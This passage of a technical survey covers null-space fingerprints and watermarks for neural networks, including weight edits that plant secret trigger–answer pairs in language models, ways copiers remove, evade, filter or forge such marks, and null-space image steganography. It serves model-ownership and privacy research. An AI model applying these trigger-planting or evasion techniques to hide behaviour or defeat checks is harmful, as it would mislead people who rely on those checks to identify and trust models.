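The low scores after both the attack and fine-tuning need a check against unmarked models. BERT scored 15.4 on SST-2 after both changes but 29.8 after fine-tuning alone, although the attack can't have strengthened the mark. Zhao and colleagues fill Q with random numbers between 0 and 1, so each row of the attacked matrix mixes all 768 original rows, and the largest features dominate every mixture. That could lower the score of any model, marked or not. They report no scores for unmarked models after the same attack,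 so the false-match rate in this situation is unknown.

The null-space score can identify an untouched copy of a model without a watermark, because any model's outputs on a fixed list of 1,500 texts have a null space. Training on the trigger helps once somebody fine-tunes the copy. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the marked BERT scored 29.8 on texts with the trigger. On texts without it, the model scored 76.2, no better than an unmarked model. Fine-tuning changes the outputs for ordinary sentences but mostly preserves those for texts with the trigger.

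The extractor also recovered nearly all the bits after pruning set 80% of the weights in each layer to zero. However, a pirate can add a second NSmark. When Zhao and colleagues added one, the first mark's bits remained fully readable and accuracy on later tasks barely changed, so the outcome of a dispute would depend on who registered a key first.

Training BERT with the mark took four hours on one graphics card, compared with three hours without it. Most models lost no more than about two points of accuracy on the later tasks, but XLNet fell from 93.6% to 88.7% on SST-2 and from 53.6% to 42.7% on its five-class version. Zhao and colleagues call NSmark a black-box method, but the authority needs the vector of 768 numbers, which a service that returns only "spam" or "not spam" doesn't provide.

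### The output subspace of a language model

NSmark's null space depends on a particular list of texts. A language model that predicts the next word also obeys linear relations that hold for every text. Its last layer computes the scores z = Uh by multiplying the final vector h by a matrix U that has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2 model, h has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so the scores always lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions, which U alone determines. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) drew attention to this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

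If a vocabulary of three words has the output rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the vector h = (a, b) gives the scores a, a + b and b. The first score minus the second plus the third is zero for every text. In GPT-2, at least 49,489 independent relations like this one hold, and an unrelated model's scores normally won't satisfy them. An examiner who has the original output layer can therefore check these relations on a single full set of scores, without a trigger or an agreed list of texts.

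The linear attack replaces U with UQ⁻¹ and h with Qh, which leaves the scores and all their relations unchanged. An examiner with full scores could also find NSmark's null space without seeing the hidden vectors. The scores for m texts form the matrix Z = UA. If the columns of U are linearly independent, Zv = 0 exactly when Av = 0, so Z and A have the same null space. If the service returns log-probabilities, the examiner can subtract one word's value from all the others to remove the constant that softmax introduces for each text.

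Fine-tuning the early layers changes A, and with it the null space that NSmark stores, but the output subspace stays the same as long as U does. If a copier replaces the output layer with a five-class classifier, the output subspace no longer identifies the model, because five scores computed from 768 numbers normally satisfy no fixed linear relation. NSmark can still work if the examiner can read the hidden vectors. The output subspace is a natural fingerprint, so, like a first-layer null space, it can't distinguish between models that reuse the same layer.

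### Edits that leave stored text alone

A third family of methods writes a secret question and answer into a finished language model by changing a few weight matrices. Their designers call these watermarks fingerprints. The methods use the null space to protect the model's ordinary behaviour from the change.

Each layer of a language model contains a block that turns the current vector into a longer one, the key k, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce a value v = Wk. Editing methods treat this block as a memory, where the key represents the text so far and the value represents the information retrieved. The owner wants an edit Δ to W that gives the trigger's key k* a new value v* without changing the values of ordinary keys. If the columns of K₀ are keys from ordinary text, those values stay the same when ΔK₀ = 0, so every row of Δ must be orthogonal to every column of K₀.

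To meet this requirement, the owner computes K₀K₀ᵀ, collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and multiplies any proposed edit by P = ÛÛᵀ. This removes the parts of the edit that ordinary keys would activate. The technique comes from AlphaEdit, a method for correcting facts in language models.

The three-pixel matrix W, with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), can serve as a small memory that maps the stored keys (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) to the values (2, 1) and (1, 2). The only direction at right angles to both keys is (1, -1, 1). The trigger's key is (1, 0, 1), its current value is (1, 1), and the owner wants (3, 0). Adding (1, -1, 1) to the first row of W and subtracting half of it from the second gives the rows (2, 0, 1) and (-0.5, 1.5, 0.5). The trigger now produces (3, 0), and the stored keys still produce their original values.

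In practice, the protection is approximate. Owners estimate K₀ from samples of text, often 100,000 passages from Wikipedia, and a sample that large usually leaves no direction that is exactly null. The edit may also change the values for keys that the sample missed. The usual formula penalises large edits, so the edit falls short of its target. For a single fingerprint, it moves the value s/(1 + s) of the way, where s is the squared length of the trigger key's null part. In the example, s is 4/3 and the edit goes 57% of the way. A trigger whose key has almost no null part can hardly be taught.

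Such an edit may survive fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent changes W by a sum of terms gkᵀ, where k is a key from the new training text and g depends on the error. If that text resembles the text behind K₀, its keys have only small components in the null space, so the updates change W little along the directions that hold the fingerprint. But common optimisers rescale each weight's update separately, so their updates no longer have this form, and fine-tuning the earlier layers changes the trigger's key. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, introduces rounding errors in every direction, including those in the null space.

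### Which fingerprints use the projection, and how they survive

At least four recent methods use this projection. *PREE* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places an invented, authoritative-sounding passage before a question about a place, and the edited model answers with the fictional name "Virendale". *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs short phrases with answers, such as "MODEL OWNER" with "MICROSOFT", and inserts ten pairs into the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in under two minutes. *From Construction to Injection* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCEdit, which teaches the model several acceptable answers to each trigger, so that the fingerprint survives if one answer fails. Only one of MCEdit's two versions uses the projection, and the figures below are for that version. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LCFEdit, which uses triggers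 that mix words from less common languages, because fine-tuning on English text should disturb them less.

The table shows how often a trigger produced its secret answer, in percent. Ranges cover different fine-tuning datasets.

| Method | Tested by | Model | Before | Fine-tuned | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREE | Its designers | Llama-3-8B | 92 | 51–64 | – | – |
| PREE | Its designers | Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 97–98 | – | – |
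| PREE | LCFEdit's designers | Qwen3.5-9B | 90 | 67–74 | 78 | 71 |
| FPEdit | Its designers | Four models | 100 | 94–100 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| FPEdit | MCEdit's designers | Llama-3.2-3B | 98 | 45–50 | 96 | 83 |
| FPEdit | MCEdit's designers | Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 66–73 | 89 | 15 |
| FPEdit | LCFEdit's designers | Llama-3.2-3B | 89 | 84–86 | 88 | 83 |
| MCEdit | Its designers | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 56–78 | 100 | 99 |
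| MCEdit | Its designers | Qwen3-8B | 100 | 80–90 | 96 | 59 |
| LCFEdit | Its designers | Llama-3.2-3B | 93 | 88–89 | 92 | 88 |
| LCFEdit | Its designers | Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 88–94 | 95 | 95 |

FPEdit looks extremely robust in its designers' tests and much less robust in MCEdit's. The tests used different models, but that can't fully explain the gap, because results also differ on the same model. After Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on general instructions or mathematics, about half of FPEdit's fingerprints survived in MCEdit's tests and most survived in LCFEdit's. Details such as the triggers and the length of fine-tuning evidently matter a lot. Cui and colleagues also print almost identical figures on three different models for LoRA, a baseline that fine-tunes the fingerprint into small added matrices. This suggests a copying error and is a reason for caution about their other comparisons.

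Eight-bit quantisation does little harm in most of these tests, but four-bit quantisation can destroy a fingerprint. FPEdit on Qwen3-8B fell from 99.6% to 15%, and even MCEdit fell to 59%. MCEdit's spare answers seem to help. In a quantised Llama model, Li and colleagues found that one trigger's fourth answer, which had supplied nearly 40% of the successes, had disappeared, while its second answer had risen to over 40%.

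A fingerprint that survives can still appear by accident. Wang and colleagues found no false activations of FPEdit in 1,000 ordinary prompts. But in the MCEdit paper's tests, the secret answer appeared 59% of the time when the capitalised trigger phrases came at the end of other sentences. An owner who relied on such an answer would have to show that the trigger's wording hadn't appeared in someone's question by chance.

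LCFEdit weakens the projection's guarantee. After computing the protected edit Δ, Cui and colleagues strengthen its component in the directions typical of the trigger's language, relative to the rest. The final edit is Δ′ = (1 - α)Δ + αΔP_L, where P_L projects onto those directions and α is usually 0.25. The first term doesn't change the outputs for stored keys, but the second generally does, because P_L can turn a stored key into one that Δ affects. In the small example, suppose the trigger's language corresponds to the first entry of the key. The stored key (1, 1, 0) should produce (2, 1), but the adjusted edit makes it produce (2.25, 0.875).

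Still, the measured damage was small. Averaged over three models, LCFEdit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 72.5% to 72.3%. In the same experiments, AlphaEdit, which keeps the projection intact, lost 2.0 to 4.5 points across three benchmarks. In the MCEdit experiments, which used other models and benchmarks, no editing method, including AlphaEdit, lost more than 0.18 points.

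## Removing, evading and forging null-space fingerprints

The tests in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* and those of Bradshaw used unmodified models and honest participants. Someone who copies a model and wants to escape detection can change it, screen the probes or claim the model as their own. Most of our conclusions about these threats come from the algebra, because the closest measurements were made on related methods.

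### Changes that leave the null space alone

A copier can rewrite the first layer without changing what the network computes. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (Mohan, 2026) proves this for a class of functions that includes ReLU networks. The copier can reorder the units of a hidden layer and multiply each by a positive number, provided the next layer reverses both changes. In the three-pixel network, swapping the rows of W and doubling the new first row gives (0, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 0). If the final sum then halves the first output, every image gets the same total as before. An examiner who compares the two matrices entry by entry finds that they differ, but both still send v = (1, -1, 1) to zero.

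Reordering and scaling both replace W by RW, where R is an invertible matrix, so the null space stays the same, as it does under the linear attack on NSmark. Rotations, which mix the hidden units, also preserve the null space. But ReLU acts on each unit separately, so to rotate the units of a ReLU network without changing its outputs, a copier would have to add a linear layer that reverses the rotation before the ReLU, and the probes would still work.

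A copier can also add units to the first layer and give their outputs zero weight in the next layer. The extra rows in the first-layer matrix may shrink its null space to just the zero vector, but the network's output stays the same for every image, including the probes. Sending probes is therefore more reliable than comparing null spaces computed from the two sets of weights.

### Drift under fine-tuning and quantisation

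Fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation replace W by W + ΔW. A null perturbation δ then changes the layer's output by ΔW·δ, which grows in proportion to the size of δ. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.01 to the first weight of W, so its first row becomes (1.01, 1, 0). The total for x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) rises from 2.1 to 2.102. The table shows how much each probe then changes the total. The unrelated model has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

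| Added to x | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1v | 0 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| -0.2v | 0 | -0.002 | -0.4 |
| 10v (outside the pixel range) | 0 | 0.1 | 20 |

The copy's total always changes by 1/200 as much as the unrelated model's. If the service returns scores, the owner can therefore recognise the copy with any probe large enough for its effect to exceed rounding error. If the service returns only labels, a probe can be too large. For example, adding 10v raises the copy's total to 2.202, just over the boundary of 2.2, so the copy returns "bright" and fails the test.

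The owner can prepare by fine-tuning their own model in several ways and discarding the null directions that drift most. Under plain gradient descent, a direction drifts little if it is nearly perpendicular to the training images. A null-space edit to a language model can survive fine-tuning for the same reason. Weight decay doesn't move the null space, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

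Quantisation adds a rounding error to every weight. If the rounding levels span four standard deviations either side of zero and the errors are independent, the typical error is roughly 0.9% of a typical weight with 8 bits and 15% with 4 bits. A null perturbation would then change the first-layer output of an 8-bit copy by about 0.9% as much as it changes an unrelated model's, and that of a 4-bit copy by about 15% as much. An 8-bit copy should still be easy to recognise, but a 4-bit copy could be hard to recognise from labels alone. Nobody has tested how quantisation affects a null-space fingerprint.

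The closest measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who tested their single-model images on models with the same design but different weights. Accuracy was 8.2% to 21.0% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and at most 1.2% on ImageNet. They had made their CIFAR-10 models by fine-tuning the ImageNet ones for ten passes, and the labels in their results imply that each pair was a model and its fine-tuned version. If so, fine-tuning was enough to make the fine-tuned version fail on nearly all the images.

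However, the perturbations may have been far larger than a probe could be. Taken literally, Wang and colleagues' definition of strength gives noise with a typical size of about 25, on inputs that normally lie between about -3 and 3. They also rescale the noise for each image, so its true size is uncertain. Noise that fits the pixel range, and the drift it causes, would be at least roughly ten times smaller. The result is a good reason to avoid very strong probes, but we can't infer from it how often ordinary ones would survive.

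Other fingerprints are designed from the start to recognise modified copies. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) take multiple-choice questions and search for extra text for each one that switches the original model from its usual answer to one it previously gave a low probability. Fine-tuned and quantised descendants tend to make the same switch, while independent models mostly don't. Across four model families, a randomly chosen descendant outscored a randomly chosen independent model 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 79% to 91% for three earlier methods. Wu and colleagues limit the strength of the text because very strong text also switches independent models. Making a null probe too strong causes the opposite error, in which the owner's own descendants stop matching.

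### New networks and new input stages

A copier can also use distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce the original's answers. The new network starts from its own random weights and only has to match the original on the training images. Suppose the first two pixels are equal in every ordinary image. The original's total is the first pixel plus twice the second plus the third. For these images, that equals three times the first plus the third, and a new network could learn this simpler sum. Both networks give (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) a total of 2.4. Adding 0.1v gives (0.6, 0.4, 1.0), for which the original still returns 2.4 but the new network returns 2.8, so the owner's test would classify the distilled copy as an unrelated model.

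The nearest evidence on distillation comes from Bradshaw's two molecule networks. They shared a design and training data, but the rotations that left their outputs unchanged differed between them. This wasn't a test of distillation, because neither network was trained on the other's outputs. Bradshaw lists how null fibres change during training as an open question.

The same gap lets a copier remove the fingerprint deliberately. They can change the weights along directions that ordinary images don't use, which makes the probes fail without reducing accuracy. They could also replace the first layer and train a new one to produce similar features. In ResNet-50, this layer has only 9,408 of about 25 million weights, so replacing it takes much less computation than training a new network.

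The owner could respond by choosing null directions along which ordinary images vary. If the first and third pixels were always equal instead, any network that computed a weighted sum of the pixels and matched the original on ordinary images would have to ignore v. But an independent network that had learned the task well would ignore it too. The directions that best identify a model may therefore be the easiest to remove. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bradshaw measured this trade-off.

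Someone who wants to keep the stolen network can put a new processing stage in front of it. If the service halves the first pixel before applying W, the vector v reaches the layer as (0.5, -1, 1) and changes its first output by -0.5, so the probe fails. The null vectors of the whole service are now the multiples of (2, -1, 1). An owner who knows about a linear stage like this can allow for it, as with resizing. Halving a pixel also changes the answers to ordinary images (from 2.1 to 2.0 for x), so a copier would probably choose something milder, such as a slight blur.

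Lossy compression can disturb the probes even if nobody intends it to. When Wang and colleagues re-encoded their perturbed CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at quality 75, the accuracy of the intended model, ViT-Base, fell from nearly 99% to 68.4%. If probes behaved similarly, a true copy would fail about a third of them. An owner could allow for that by sending more probes and compressing the control images the same way.

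A processing stage makes no difference to the probes if the first layer reverses it. Mohan shows that a network can do this for any invertible linear change to its input. For example, a service might swap the red and blue channels and reorder the first layer's weights to match. People who send images would get the same answers as before, but an examiner who reads the weights without knowing about the swap would compute the wrong null space.

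### Filtering the probes

Xu and colleagues list stealthiness among the properties a fingerprint needs, meaning that it should be hard for unauthorised people to detect or suppress. Large null perturbations are not very stealthy. When Wang and colleagues showed their perturbed street scene to several commercial models, the models described visual static, a woven fabric or a hidden-picture puzzle. A service could use such a model to reject strange images or answer them at random.

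A copier who has the weights can build a more precise filter by splitting each incoming image into its row part and null part and flagging images with an unusually large null part. Cook and colleagues' outlier score, which is low when the null part is large, would easily catch x + 10v. Perturbations that stay within the pixel range are much harder to detect. The score is 0.89 for x + 0.1v and 1 for x - 0.2v, compared with 0.94 for x.

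The owner can therefore keep the probes small or take the null part from another ordinary photograph, as Li and Short do when they combine two images. The owner should also avoid sending a plain image and its probe close together, because two different images with exactly the same first-layer output almost never occur in ordinary traffic, and a copier who logs these outputs would notice the pair. For an exact copy, the owner can send the probe alone and compare the answer with the original model's.

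Selective filtering also leaves evidence, because the operator of an unrelated service has no reason to treat the owner's null directions differently from other noise. If a service handles control perturbations normally but repeatedly refuses or scrambles null perturbations of the same size and similar appearance, it may be using the stolen weights to recognise the null perturbations. Rejecting all noisy images does not provide this evidence.

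The owner can also avoid crafted probes. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) points out that inputs designed for one exact model lose their guarantee after the model is retrained or quantised. In tests on more than 1,000 networks, it finds that unmodified images are enough to detect a model and its variants, or to identify which family it came from. A filter for strange images can't remove these probes. But the owner loses the exact prediction that a null probe provides and must rely on statistical differences between models' answers.

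### Why a match doesn't show who came first

Anyone with the weights can compute the same null space as the owner. More broadly, *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes fingerprints read from an unaltered model because anyone who can query the model may be able to extract similar features and claim ownership. This would be harder for null spaces but perhaps not impossible, since Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could estimate a model's low-sensitivity directions from queries alone.

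The amount of drift doesn't show which model came first either. The original three-pixel layer ignores (1, -1, 1), and the fine-tuned copy, with first row (1.01, 1, 0), ignores (1, -1.01, 1.01). The original's null vector changes the copy's first output by 0.01, and the copy's null vector changes the original's by -0.01. Both changes are the same size, so an examiner can tell only that the models are close.

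Fingerprinting methods that add a mark to a model can sometimes show which claimant had the model first. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) considers a model that one company publishes, a second fine-tunes and a third fine-tunes again. If the first two both claim the third company's version, the first can win by showing that its mark was already in the second company's version. This works because a company has to fine-tune a model to add its mark. A null-space fingerprint requires no fine-tuning. If all three companies leave the first layer unchanged, null-space probes can't show who had the model first, because all three versions have the same null space and either claimant's probes work on all of them.

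The owner therefore needs evidence of the date, which a commitment can provide. Before releasing the model, the owner computes a hash of the weights together with a secret random number, and a trusted party records the hash and the date. The hash doesn't reveal the weights. In a dispute, the owner gives the weights and the number to a judge, who recomputes the hash and derives the null space. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) explains that this stops a claim forged afterwards because the forger needs access to the model and gets it only after the owner has committed to it, so the forger's commitment has a later date. This fails if someone steals the weights and registers them before the owner does.

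A registration date doesn't prevent a false claim prepared in advance. The same paper considers an accuser who registers evidence designed to match models that others will later train independently. With null spaces, the accuser could register perturbations that are too small to affect most models' outputs, or that change only details lost in resizing, so nearly every model would pass the fingerprint test. The judge should therefore derive the probes from the registered weights and follow all six steps of the test.

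### Keys and marks

A secret key can stop the claimant from choosing convenient probes. The claimant commits to the key along with the weights. During the dispute, the judge picks a fresh random number, generates pseudorandom noise from the key and that number, projects the noise onto the null space, and scales it to fit the pixel range. The projection matrix is the same whichever null-space basis a program returns, so another examiner can reproduce the probes. Nobody has tested this for null-space fingerprints, but it combines only standard steps.

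The key provides limited protection, because adding any vector in the null space to an input doesn't change a copy's output. A rival who has the weights can choose another key and make probes that work equally well. The key also doesn't hide the probes from a copier, who already knows that they all contain null perturbations. It shows only that the claimant didn't pick the probes after studying the suspect model.

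The owner has to change the model to make the key itself matter. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, by Yao, Song and Jin, does this with NeuralMark, which stores a watermark in the weights. The paper distinguishes a forging attack, which finds a false key that fits the existing weights, from an overwriting attack, which replaces the owner's mark with another. A hash turns the owner's key into 256 bits, which also determine which weights carry the mark. The owner repeats the bits along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and repeats the selection on the remaining weights. In a small example with 16 weights, the owner's bits are 1010 and an attacker's are 0110. The owner and attacker each keep eight weights after the first round, with four in common. After the second round, they each keep four and have none in common, so the attacker's mark doesn't disturb the owner's.

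A verifier accepts the mark if at least 88.29% of the bits match. Yao and colleagues calculate that a forged key would reach this level with a probability below 1/2¹²⁸, assuming the hash behaves like a random function. They also show that the same bits must select the weights, because an attacker who could choose the weights freely could pick ones whose signs already match a false mark. Similarly, a claimant in a null-space dispute shouldn't be free to choose the images and perturbations after seeing the suspect model.

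If a model contains two NeuralMarks, the owner can submit a version that contains only the first, while the attacker has no version with only the second. This doesn't work for null spaces, because nobody adds a null space to a model and every version has one.

*iSeal* also protects the test from a copier who can read the weights and alter the service's answers. A registration authority uses a secret key to generate an encoder, a small network that scrambles text. The owner then trains the language model to recover the original text. In a dispute, the judge sends scrambled text to the suspect service and measures how closely the reply matches the original. An error-correcting code allows for some tampering with the reply. The judge uses different text each time, so a copier can't defeat the test by training the model to forget earlier probes. Xiong and colleagues report that verification succeeded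 every time on 12 language models, against more than ten attacks.

By the definition used here, *iSeal* is a watermark, since the owner trains the model to respond to the key. A null-space fingerprint also offers a nearly unlimited supply of fresh probes and doesn't require training, but it can't connect the model to one person's key, so its owner depends on the dated commitment and on someone trustworthy to record it. *FIT-Print*, a fingerprint designed to resist false claims, also depends on a trusted registry. The paper acknowledges that none existed when it was written and suggests that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could run one. It also has no formal proof that the method resists false claims.

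## Hiding what an image shows from human viewers

Null perturbations can also keep people from seeing what an image shows. They can't remove the image's row part, so this works only if people can't make out the picture from what remains.

### Pushing an image away from the original

In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen's group proposes this disguise for sensitive images that a user sends to an outside server. If u₁, …, u_d are perpendicular null-space basis vectors of length 1, any disguised version of the image x has the form

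x̂ = x + c₁u₁ + … + c_d u_d.

The user searches for the coefficients that maximise the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, between x̂ and x. A penalty discourages pixel values below 0 or above 1.

For an image with n pixel values, the MSE is (c₁² + … + c_d²)/n, so it depends only on the perturbation's length. Without the pixel limits, the user could increase the MSE indefinitely by scaling up a perturbation in any null direction. With the limits, some directions allow a larger MSE because the image has more room to change along them. For the three-pixel image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), adding t times v = (1, -1, 1) gives an MSE of t². The limits keep t between -0.2 and 0.1, so the MSE is largest at t = -0.2, which gives the image (0, 0.7, 0.7).

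The first pixel has now reached its limit. In general, if a network has d null dimensions, the best disguise within the limits has at least d pixel values that are exactly 0 or 1. The altered ResNets have 512 null dimensions, so at least 512 of the 3,072 values would be 0 or 1. Finding the best disguise is hard, so a step-by-step search will usually find only a good one. The user also has to check that the result stays within the range, because the penalty grows in proportion to a pixel's value while the MSE grows with the square of the change. A large enough perturbation outside the range therefore always scores better than one inside it.

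Chen and colleagues compared their disguised CIFAR-10 images with images to which they had added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network was ResNet-50.

| Measure | Harmless perturbation | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM (lower means less similar to the original) | 0.4719 | 0.6825 |
| LPIPS (higher means less similar to the original) | 0.2031 | 0.3007 |
| Loss of accuracy | 0.00% | 32.46% |

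SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images one small window at a time. For windows a and b, it is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + k₁)(2σₐ_b + k₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + k₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + k₂)),

where μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₐ_b is the covariance of the two windows, and k₁ and k₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and images with unrelated patterns score near 0. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a trained network and measures how far apart their internal features are. Its designers weighted the features to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0.

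The harmless perturbations hide more than the noise does when measured by SSIM, but less when measured by LPIPS. Image networks often respond to similar patterns in their first layers, so perturbations that are harmless to ResNet-50 may also have less effect on the network that LPIPS uses. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two methods give "a similar level of privacy" and that only theirs preserves the network's output.

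Privacy similar to what this noise provides is weak, though, because people can normally recognise a photograph easily through Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An SSIM of 0.47 isn't very low either. In a window where the picture's values have a standard deviation of 0.1, adding independent noise of the same strength gives an SSIM of about 0.68, and noise about 1.5 times as strong gives 0.47.

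The small null space is probably part of the reason. The altered ResNet's first layer responds to 2,560 of the image's 3,072 dimensions, and the disguise changes none of them. A viewer may even be able to make out the original by shrinking or blurring the picture. The three-pixel layer, for example, adds up neighbouring pixels. A null perturbation never changes those sums, so a blur that averages the same neighbours removes it completely. Trained first layers often include filters that act like a blur. If the ResNet's does, any null perturbation, however strong, leaves a slightly blurred version of the original intact.

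### Making one image look like another

Li and Short replace the null part of an image instead of adding noise to it. They call this steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The sender chooses a hidden image H, whose class the network should report, and a cover image C, which people should see. The combined image is

S = α₁H_row + α₂C_null,

where H_row is the row part of the hidden image, C_null is the null part of the cover, and α₁ and α₂ are numbers between 0 and 1. The first layer ignores C_null, and it would also have ignored the null part of H. The network therefore gives S exactly the same answer as α₁H, a faded copy of the hidden image.

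Suppose the three-pixel network takes pixel values from -1 (black) to 1 (white), the cover is (0.9, -0.9, 0.6), and the hidden image is (0.5, 0.6, 1). The cover's null part is (0.8, -0.8, 0.8), and the hidden image's row part is (0.2, 0.9, 0.7). With α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 0.9, the combined image is (0.76, -0.54, 0.86). It has the cover's light-dark-light pattern, but the layer's output is (0.22, 0.32), the same as for the hidden image at a fifth of its contrast.

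Li and Short tested the method on their digit network. They fixed α₁ at 0.2 and chose the largest α₂ that kept every pixel in range, usually about 0.5. In one example, a picture that looked like a 7 contained the row part of a 2, and the network classified it as a 2 with 99.9% confidence. It classified a 5 hidden behind a 3 as a 5 with the same confidence. The method suits this network because the cover can use 752 of the 784 dimensions, while the hidden digit's row part has only 32 and looks like noise to people.

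A larger α₁ leaves less room for the cover, which becomes fainter and noisier, but a smaller α₁ makes the hidden image harder for the network to classify. When Li and Short faded the inputs of one digit network, its accuracy stayed above 95% down to an α₁ of 0.3 but dropped sharply once α₁ fell below 0.2.

Biases are one cause of this drop. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by 0.2 multiplies every score by 0.2, so the network becomes less confident but the label can't change. Biases don't shrink with the image, so they can change the label. To prevent this, Li and Short trained the network on both the original digits and copies faded to 0.2. It then classified 99.78% of the faded training digits correctly, with an average confidence of 99.77%.

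Li and Short kept 50,000 digits that the network classified correctly at both contrasts. Any of these can be hidden under any cover, and apart from rounding errors the network must return the right label. They say the method doesn't involve retraining, and the null space can indeed come from any trained network. But a network that wasn't trained on faded images may need a larger α₁, which makes the cover harder to see.

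Li and Short's least confident example comes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes. The network classified a shirt hidden behind a pair of trousers as a shirt with 86.4% confidence and gave 13.4% to "T-shirt/top". The faded shirt on its own also got 86.4%, so the trousers had no effect. The confidence was low because fading makes it hard to see the buttons and collar that distinguish a shirt from a T-shirt. Across the Fashion-MNIST images that they kept, fading lowered the average confidence from 99.74% to 97.22%.

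The method also worked on handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 photographs, but the photographs looked noisier. Removing the row part takes more detail from a colourful photograph than from a simple digit or letter, whose null part keeps most of what people see. Li and Short recommend a larger null space for colourful cover images. They show example pictures and leave readers to judge the likeness by eye.

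Li and Short's method has two advantages over adding noise to a private photograph. A picture of an ordinary object attracts less attention than a picture full of static. The combined image also contains nothing of the hidden image's null part, whereas Chen and colleagues leave the original's null part under the perturbation, where some of it may still be visible.

### Targeted noise and visible signatures

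Liu and colleagues had already used the null spaces of vision transformers to make one image look like another to people. For each patch, they subtract the source image, which the model should classify, from the target image, which people should see. They then use a least-squares solver to find the null vector closest to this difference, and add that vector to the source. The result is the source's row part plus the target's null part, which is Li and Short's formula with α₁ and α₂ both equal to 1. Because neither image is faded, the model needs no special training, but some pixels may go out of range.

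The resulting pictures resembled their targets, though not perfectly, and the model gave them the same labels as the sources with roughly the same confidence. The model's saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, also matched those of the sources, as the algebra predicts. This suggests that a mismatch between the saliency map and the picture, such as a bird-shaped highlight on a picture of a car, could reveal the trick.

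The same calculation can add a visible signature to a picture. Liu and colleagues embossed the logo of a machine-learning conference on ordinary photographs. The model's predicted class never changed, and its confidence in that class changed by about 0.0001. An owner could mark pictures this way without noticeably changing the output of the one model that has to process them. Only the part of a signature that lies in the model's null space can appear, so most signatures would look faint or distorted if the null space were small.

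### Distorting digits on a sphere

Bradshaw distorts images of handwritten digits painted on a sphere instead of adding anything to them. The distortions are Möbius transformations, which preserve angles but not sizes. A transformation of strength t shrinks lengths by a factor of up to eᵗ in one area of the sphere and stretches them by up to the same factor on the opposite side. Bradshaw also rotates the sphere at random before and after each distortion. A transformation of strength 2 made one digit unrecognisable, but the classifier still labelled it a 2. A different transformation of strength 0.5 left the digit much clearer but changed the label to 6.

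For the main test, Bradshaw searched for a transformation of each of 200 digits that was stronger than 2 and kept the classifier's label. Bradshaw found one for every digit, with a median strength of 2.5, enough to change lengths by a factor of 12. The labels all stayed the same only because Bradshaw selected the transformations for this. Random transformations of the same strength kept the label 8.5% of the time, so a user who picks them at random would need about 12 tries per image. The search preserved only the label, so the individual scores could change.

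To measure how well the digits were hidden, Bradshaw compared the original and masked images. The correlation was -0.02 between their pixels and 0.19 between the coefficients that the classifier uses to represent them. Bradshaw concludes that the masked images bear no visual resemblance to the originals. The example pictures support this, but the pixel correlation is weak evidence. Turning the sphere moves the digit, which can bring the correlation close to zero while leaving the digit readable.

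Bradshaw also trained a separate network on undistorted digits to act as an attacker. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% on the originals to 54% on the masked digits. Guessing would give about 10%, so the masking often failed against this network. Bradshaw's fingerprinting experiment had already shown that transformations that keep a digit's label for one classifier often keep it for another.

When Bradshaw added enough Gaussian noise to match the loss of pixel correlation, the classifier kept its label only 7.5% of the time. This comparison makes noise look worse than it is, because reducing the correlation to even 0.02 takes independent noise about 50 times as strong as the picture's own variation, far more than is needed to hide a digit. A fairer comparison would use just enough noise to reduce the attacker's accuracy to 54%.

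A user without access to the model would need Bradshaw's precomputed table. With it, the classifier kept its label for 51.5% of new digits, compared with 11% for random transformations of the same strength. In the best case, the quarter of digits closest to a reference, it kept its label 84% of the time.

### Rotating molecules

Bradshaw's molecule experiment shows that a null-fibre transformation can preserve a model's output exactly and still hide almost nothing. For each of 200 molecules, Bradshaw found a rotation of more than 45 degrees that left the predicted energy unchanged. Bradshaw then compared the rotation with Gaussian noise strong enough to meet a standard of differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record.

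| Result | Null-fibre rotation | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the predicted energy (electronvolts) | About 10⁻¹² | 80,120 |
| Correlation between original and altered distances between atoms | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| Attacker's error in estimating the molecule's size (ångströms) | 0.098 | 34.4 |

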